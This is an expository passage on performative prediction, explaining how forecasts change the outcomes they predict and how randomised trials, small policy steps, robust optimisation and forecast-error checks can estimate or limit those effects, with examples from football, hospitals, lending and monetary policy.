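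The separation often fails. Suppose a student's percentage chance of passing a course is $0.4x+0.3\hat y$, where $x$ is an entrance-exam mark and $\hat y$ is the published forecast, and the school has always published the mark itself as its forecast. In the records, the chance of passing is then always 0.7 times the mark. A model that uses only the mark fits the records perfectly, and so does one that uses only the forecast. If the school now publishes a forecast of 50 for a student with a mark of 80, the real chance of passing is 47%, but the first model predicts 56% and the second 35%.

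Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the records can separate the influences:

| What the old forecasts were like | How this reveals their effect | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | Similar people saw different forecasts | Randomness wide enough to cover the new forecasts |
| More complex than the direct effect of the features | Bends in the outcomes match bends in the forecasts | The direct effect really is simpler, and the forecast adds to it in proportion |
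| In steps, such as "high" and "low" | Outcomes jump where the forecast does | The direct effect is smooth, and the two effects add up |

With some randomness, two students with marks of 80 might see forecasts of 70 and 90. Their chances of passing would be 53% and 59%. Dividing this 6-point difference by the 20-point difference in forecasts gives the effect of 0.3.

They tested the method on US census data with a simulated effect of forecasts on income. They fitted the second model under one set of forecasts and tested it under a very different set. When the old forecasts were an exact linear function of the features, adding them as an input made the predictions worse, as it does for the student. In each of the three favourable situations, adding them brought the error down to that of a model trained on the new data, and a small amount of randomness was enough to achieve this.

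This is possible only if organisations keep the forecasts. An analyst who has only the features and outcomes cannot tell which forecasts people saw, and the benchmark data sets researchers share rarely include them. The method also assumes that a forecast affects only the person it concerns and does not change who appears in the data.

Many hospitals act when a patient's risk score crosses a threshold. Comparing patients just above and just below the threshold gives the effect of that action for patients near it. But if the hospital keeps refitting its score, earlier patients' outcomes change later patients' scores. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) therefore compares patients by the risks they would have had under the models and thresholds used earlier.

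### Learning how people respond to a model

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that recording a distribution map directly, by noting what data each model produces, would cover only the models somebody had tried, and could be expensive or unethical. They knew of no researchers who had done it. To say anything about an untried model, analysts need a theory of how people respond.

Bracale, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction*, assume that a model affects the data only by changing people's actions. In their main example, an employer hires applicants who score above a pass mark, and workers decide whether to pay for training. Training is worthwhile if it raises the chance of being hired by enough to cover a cost that differs from worker to worker. With invented numbers, an employer who tried three pass marks might see this:

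| Pass mark | Trained workers who pass | Untrained workers who pass | Gain from training | Workers who train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 85% | 10 points | 8% |
| Medium | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 45% |
| High | 30% | 5% | 25 points | 20% |

More workers train when the gain is larger, so an untried pass mark with a gain of 35 points should lead between 20% and 45% of them to train. Bracale and colleagues fit a rising curve to the results from marks already tried and use it to choose the next one. Their method alternates between trying marks to improve the curve and using the mark that currently looks best, with each round lasting twice as long as the one before.

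The calculation is right only if the test keeps measuring skill in the same way. If workers learn to pass it without becoming more skilled, the percentages in the second and third columns change too. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) proves that when we are uncertain how people will respond, some error can remain no matter how much data we have from the old situation.

### Randomising the advice

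Random assignment deals with hidden causes directly, because nothing about a team or patient can affect who gets the advice. Football has no such data because, as Lopez points out, coaches do not decide at random whether to pass.

Suppose coaches flipped a coin to decide whether to go for it on the roughly ten fourth downs per team per season where the study found them too cautious. If going for it raised the probability of winning by an average of 2.2 percentage points, a trial would need about 8,100 decisions in each group, or about 50 NFL seasons, to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit in wins and losses. Estimating how often the attempts succeed, to within five percentage points either way, would take about 385 attempts, which the league would produce in two to three seasons.

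A trial can randomise the advice and leave the decision to the expert. Suppose a hospital shows doctors its score for a random half of its high-risk patients, and doctors give the drug to half of those patients and none of the others. The death rate is 25% where doctors see the score and 40% where they do not, so showing the score lowers the death rate by 15 percentage points. Dividing this by 0.5, the increase in the share of patients treated, gives a reduction of 30 points among patients whose treatment changed. This is the effect of the drug on those patients, provided the score affects patients only by changing who gets the drug.

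Once a score is in general use, a *held-out group* can continue part of this comparison. Suppose a hospital calculates scores for 1,000 high-risk patients but hides 100 of them, chosen at random, from doctors. About 40 of those 100 patients die, compared with 90 of the other 900. The hospital learns that the score still predicts untreated risk correctly and that acting on it still helps. But about 30 people die who would have lived if their doctors had seen the score. A permanent held-out group is easier to justify for advertisements, or for medical advice whose benefit is still in doubt.

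*Exploration* means continuing to take some actions that currently look worse. It is the usual way to escape a self-confirming equilibrium, where a wrong belief persists because nobody acts against it. In the earlier example, teams always kicked because they underestimated going for it, which was better by two percentage points. If they went for it on a random 5% of those fourth downs, the results would eventually correct the belief. This could be very slow, because a standard error of one percentage point requires about 2,400 attempts, and at a 5% rate that many attempts would take 48,000 fourth downs.

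Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study how to choose the probability of taking each action. Favoring actions with high rewards reduces the noise in the estimates, but it can leave too little data on actions that a future policy might take. Some programs change the probabilities as results arrive. Their data remain usable if they record the probability of each choice when they make it, and *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) explains how doubly robust estimates stay right on average when the probabilities change.

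Analysts who watch a trial continuously may stop it when a policy looks good only by chance. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) gives methods that stay valid however often analysts check the results. These methods assume that a policy's value does not change during the trial. This assumption can fail if people respond to advice because it is new and later tire of it.

### From one adopter to everyone

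A trial in one team or clinic measures the effect of a change made only there. In the invented run-pass game, the gain from passing on every play would last only until defences adjusted. Likewise, an airline may find that a new fare raises revenue on one route before its rivals change their fares.

Even a large randomised trial can miss such effects if the people in it compete with each other. Imagine towns with 1,000 job seekers and 500 vacancies each. Advice on applications makes a person twice as likely to be hired as someone without it, but it creates no jobs:

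| Share of job seekers advised | Advised people hired | Others hired | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 50% |
| Half | 67% | 33% | 50% |
| All | 50% | – | 50% |

In a trial within one town, people given the advice would be 33 percentage points more likely to get a job than people without it. That comparison is correct, but half of the difference arises because the advice lowers the chances of people who don't get it, and giving it to everyone would not improve anyone's chances.

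Randomising whole towns makes it possible to measure the effect of general adoption by comparing towns where everyone gets advice with towns where nobody does. In this example, that effect is zero. Adding towns where half the job seekers get advice also shows that the advice harms those who don't get it, since they do worse than job seekers in towns with no advice. The towns must be separate enough that job seekers in one do not compete for vacancies in another.

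The price is a smaller effective sample, because people in the same town share its economy. If a proportion $\rho$ of the variation in outcomes is between towns and each town has $m$ people, the variance of an average is larger than for unrelated people by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Even if only 1% of the variation in outcomes is between towns, a trial with 20,000 people in 20 towns of 1,000 gives about as much information as a trial with 1,800 unrelated people. Grouping people by town reduces the effective sample size by a factor of about 11.

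When there is only one group, a trial can randomise time periods. For example, a navigation service could publish its traffic forecast in randomly chosen weeks and withhold it in the others, so that every driver in the city faces the same policy at the same time. But the effects of one week's policy can last into later weeks. In the earlier example of outcomes with memory, switching at random every round would measure only the immediate effect of 0.6, not the eventual effect of 1.5. Longer periods give people more time to adjust but leave fewer periods to compare.

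The NFL is also a single group, since its teams all play in the same league. It could randomise fourth-down advice by season, but coaches who had learned to go for it in one season would still know how in the next, when the advice was to kick.

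## Limiting how far advice departs from past behaviour

An analyst who cannot model or test in advance how others will respond to a change can limit the damage by changing behaviour a little, measuring the result, and deciding whether to change it again. In the invented run-pass game, when an offence switched from passing on 20% of plays to passing on all of them, its average fell from 4.0 yards per play to 3.0 once defences had adapted. If it instead passed ten percentage points more often each season, and defences fully adapted every time, it would average 4.1 yards per play at 30%, 4.8 at 40% and 4.5 at 50%, and would then return to 40%, which is the equilibrium. It would find this equilibrium without a model of how defences respond, and no season would average less than the original 4.0 yards per play.

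### Mixing the old policy with the new

Kakade and Langford turned this idea into an algorithm, *conservative policy iteration*. If $\pi$ is the past policy and $\pi'$ is the advised one, people follow the advice with probability $\alpha$ and their old habits otherwise:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\pi'(a\mid s)$$

A small enough step of this kind improves on the old policy even when the advice is good on average but wrong in some states, whereas a full switch may not.

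For example, suppose the advice has an advantage of 1 point in ordinary positions but −4 points in an unusual one, which the model misjudges because it had few records of it. Under the old policy, 10% of decisions come in the unusual position, so the average advantage is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4, or 0.5 points. But each time a team follows the advice, the chance that its next decision comes in the unusual position is 30% instead of 10%. By the performance difference formula, the true gain per decision is then $0.5\alpha-\alpha^2$:

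| Share of decisions that follow the advice | Gain forecast from the old records | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The expected gain grows with $\alpha$ because the team follows the advice more often, but the error grows with $\alpha^2$ because the team must follow the advice twice, first to reach the unusual position and then to make the mistake there.

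An analyst usually doesn't know how the mix of positions will change. Kakade and Langford's bound covers the worst case. Let $J$ be a policy's average value from the starting positions, $\bar A$ the average advantage of the advice over the states that the old policy visits, and $\varepsilon$ the size of its largest advantage or disadvantage in any state. Then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi)\ge\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\bar A-\frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

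where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The bound is very cautious. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\bar A=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=4$, it guarantees an improvement only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.7%, although in the example any step up to about half would help.

Before each step, the algorithm re-estimates the average advantage and stops if the estimate is less than twice its possible error. If the method that picks the new policy can miss the best available advantage by a tenth of the largest possible reward, the algorithm can take up to 7,200 rounds. That is practical in a computer simulation but not in a league that plays one season a year. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), no version of the algorithm keeps its guarantee for each step when a fitted function approximates the values.

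The bound assumes that the transition probabilities stay fixed. If people react, the harm may not shrink with the square of the step. In Lucas's inflation example, raising inflation by one point instead of two halves the initial gain in output, but in both cases the gain eventually disappears as people adjust their expectations.

### Interventions too small to change beliefs

*Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) looked for changes in monetary policy small enough that the public would not revise its beliefs about the policy in force. Leeper and Zha divided the effect of a change into two parts. The *direct effect* is what happens if beliefs stay the same, and a model fitted to past data can forecast it. The *expectations-formation effect* arises when people change their beliefs and then their behaviour, as Lucas described.

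Their measure of modesty is

$$z=\frac{\text{direct effect of the intervention}}{\text{usual standard deviation of such effects}}$$

An intervention is *modest* if the absolute value of $z$ stays well below 2 throughout the period of interest. The public then sees nothing that would be surprising under the existing policy, so it has little reason to think the policy has changed.

Leeper and Zha tested the measure in a simulated economy that switches between two policies, with money growing by about 3% a year under one and 13% under the other. People in this economy infer from money growth which policy is probably in force. The table gives the effects on output after four years, in the units of $z$. Surprises are measured in standard deviations of the usual monthly surprise in money growth.

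| Intervention | Direct effect ($z$) | Effect of changed beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 a month for 48 months | 3.45 | −3.50 |
| 0.33 a month for 48 months | 1.61 | −0.63 |
| 8 a month for 4 months | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| 0.67 a month for 48 months, with more similar policies | 3.32 | −0.06 |

The first and third interventions have the same total size. The large, brief one convinced people that policy had changed, but they changed their minds back when it ended. The small, persistent one gradually lowered their confidence in the old policy from 98% to 4%, which eliminated the whole gain in output. In the last row, beliefs barely changed despite a high $z$ because the two policies were similar, so a high $z$ is a warning but does not prove that the forecast will fail. The forecast can also fail when $z$ is low if people already doubt that the old policy is still in force.

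Leeper and Zha then applied the measure to a model of the US economy. In September 1990, the Federal Reserve's main interest rate was 8.2%. Holding it there for four years would have been a large departure from past behaviour, with a $z$ for output of −7.1, because the Federal Reserve would normally have changed the rate as the economy changed. Raising the rate to 8.7% in October and 8.95% for the next three months was modest, with no $z$ larger than 1.5 in size. Compared with the actual path of rates, this tighter policy raised the forecast chance of a recession in 1991 from 27% to 53%, and the chance of inflation below 5.5% in both 1992 and 1993 from 36% to 57%. A modest intervention can therefore have large effects, although these are only the model's forecasts, because the Federal Reserve did not adopt the tighter policy.

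These results complicate the advice to change behaviour in small steps, because a series of steps in the same direction is a persistent intervention. Each step can be modest even if the whole series is not. An analyst should therefore calculate $z$ for the planned series as well as for the next step. Leeper later told the Richmond Fed that he did not think economists had done much work on which parts of a model to keep trusting after an unexpected change in policy.

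### When small steps are too small

Sandholtz and Bornn also recommend testing minor changes, in their case to basketball teams' shot selection, but they give no numerical limit on the size of a change. They worry mainly about extrapolating beyond the data, whereas Leeper and Zha's measure concerns what the public will infer from a change.

The effects of small changes can be impossible to measure. In Sandholtz and Bornn's simulations, only 7.5% of the Cleveland Cavaliers' plays ended in a mid-range shot with more than ten seconds left, so cutting the contested ones by 20% could affect at most 1.5% of plays. Even if each replacement gained 0.2 points, the team would gain only 0.003 points per play. If the points from a play have a standard deviation of about 1.1, the team would need about two million plays under each policy, or roughly 300 seasons, to have an 80% chance of detecting that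 gain. The drastic change they simulated, which gained 0.05 points per play, would need only about one season under each policy. Halving a gain quadruples the data needed to detect it, so a change that is small enough to be safe must also be large enough to measure.

Some improvements also require several changes at once. In the earlier example of a safe action worth 1 and a risky one, the risky action pays off only if people also play the second state well. If they make both changes on a share $x$ of occasions, the average result is

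$$1-x+1.5x^2$$

This is 0.92 when $x$ is 10% and 0.83 when $x$ is a third. It does not get back above 1 until $x$ passes two-thirds, though a full switch gives 1.5. Anyone who changes a little and stops when results get worse will give up after the first step. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that step-by-step methods are guaranteed to reach the performative optimum only if the performative risk is convex. The risk here is not convex, because it rises before it falls.

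Kakade and Langford's algorithm can miss such gains because it gives little weight to states that the current policy rarely visits. Kakade and Langford suggest starting some runs from a wider range of states. This is easy in a simulator, but a football league can't start games from positions an analyst chooses. An organisation may therefore have to calculate a large change with an explicit-behaviour model and then try all of it in one place.

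### Advice that holds under several models

Another precaution is to give advice only when all the plausible models agree on it. The earlier bootstrap study of fourth downs did this to account for chance variation in the data. An analyst can also include models that make different assumptions about how people respond.

In the invented fourth-down game, going for it is better than punting no matter which teams adopt the advice, unless defences react and cut the success rate to 25%. An analyst who finds that reaction plausible should withhold the advice, or limit it to distances where attempts would still succeed often enough to be better than punting.

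Withholding advice can hurt the team, because a coach who gets none will probably kick out of habit. If going for it was the better choice, the team gives up that advantage each time.

### Optimising against the worst nearby distribution

*Robust optimisation* covers a continuous range of possible responses instead of a list of models. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, start with a forecast $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ of the data that each model $\theta$ would produce. They then choose the model with the lowest loss under the worst distribution within a stated distance $\rho$ of that forecast:

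$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\tilde{\mathcal D}:\;KL(\tilde{\mathcal D}(\theta)\,\|\,\mathcal D(\theta))\le\rho}\;E_{z\sim\tilde{\mathcal D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

$KL$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

Their simplest example shows how this limits a change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that changing a policy by $x$ has an expected gain of $x-x^2$, so the best change is 0.5. The actual gain is $x$ times a normally distributed quantity with a standard deviation of 1. The worst distribution within distance $\rho$ of this one lowers the expected gain by $\sqrt{2\rho}\,x$. If $\rho$ is 0.08, the guaranteed gain is $x-x^2-0.4x$, and the best change shrinks to 0.3. If $\rho$ is 0.5 or more, no change has a guaranteed gain, so the best choice is to leave the policy alone.

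Xue and Sun tested the method on credit scoring, with simulated borrowers who altered their details to improve their scores. In one experiment, the lender knew how borrowers would change two of nine details and assumed that the other seven would stay the same. Ordinary optimisation did better when that assumption was true, but the robust method had a lower worst-case loss when the assumption was moderately or badly wrong.

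The result depends on $\rho$, which old data alone cannot determine. Xue and Sun suggest listing plausible responses and setting $\rho$ to the smallest distance that covers them, or choosing $\rho$ with a small sample from the new situation. The type of distance also matters, because a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence excludes any outcome that had zero probability under the original forecast. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, use a distance based on how far data points move, which allows such outcomes. They prove that repeated retraining against the worst case settles at a stable point if the loss and the response meet certain conditions.

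Robust retraining can reduce overall accuracy. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compared ordinary and robust retraining on artificial data in which 80% of people belonged to one group and 20% to another. Robust retraining raised accuracy for the smaller group from 54% to 67%, but lowered it for the larger group from 89% to 69% and overall from 83% to 68%. They also prove that robust retraining converges, but *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) criticises the proof's assumptions as unrealistic.

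### Comparing results where people did and did not follow the advice

After each step, an analyst needs to check whether the forecasts still hold. One way is to record the advice, the action taken, the forecast for that action and the result, then compare the average forecast error for decisions that followed the advice with the average for those that did not. Similar errors in both groups point to an outside change, such as a new kickoff rule. An error only where people followed the advice suggests that opponents are responding to it, or that the model misjudged a rarely used action. In either case, the organisation should pause or return to the previous step.

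Selection can produce the same pattern. In the invented table of 200 fourth downs, suppose a model advises going for it every time and correctly forecasts a 50% success rate overall. Coaches follow the advice on 80 chances with strong offences and 20 with weak ones, so 56% of attempts succeed and the forecast looks too low. If defences then adapt and cut every offence's success rate by six percentage points, 50% of attempts succeed and the forecast looks accurate, even though attempts have become harder.

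The teams that ignored the advice and kicked mostly had weak offences. They will tend to win less often than predicted by a model that leaves out team strength, which makes ignoring the advice look like a mistake even when kicking was right.

Adjusting for recorded differences such as team strength helps reduce the effect of selection. An analyst can also compare the gap between the groups with the gap before the advice came out, when some coaches were already making the choices it would recommend. This comparison removes the effect of selection only if the advice does not change which kinds of coaches make those choices.

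Analysts can vary the model deliberately instead of relying on people's own choices. Lee and Zrnic describe methods that deploy slightly altered versions of a model and measure how the data change. If the analyst also randomises which version each person gets, as in the trials described earlier, people's private reasons for following advice cannot explain differences in the results. A limited sample can still mislead. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) considers a worst case in which people in the sample respond in ways that make the forecasts come true, while the wider population's responses make them false.

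Some decisions reveal outcomes only for the people selected, leaving no comparison group to check. In an example from Valdrighi and colleagues, a lender sees repayments only from applicants it accepts. All the applicants would repay, but the lender's simple model can raise its repayment forecast for one group only by lowering it for the other. The lender starts by slightly favouring a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, and accepts only them. They all repay, so each refit pushes their forecast as high as the model allows and the other group's as low. The model looks almost perfect on the lender's records but is badly wrong about the nine in ten applicants the lender rejects.
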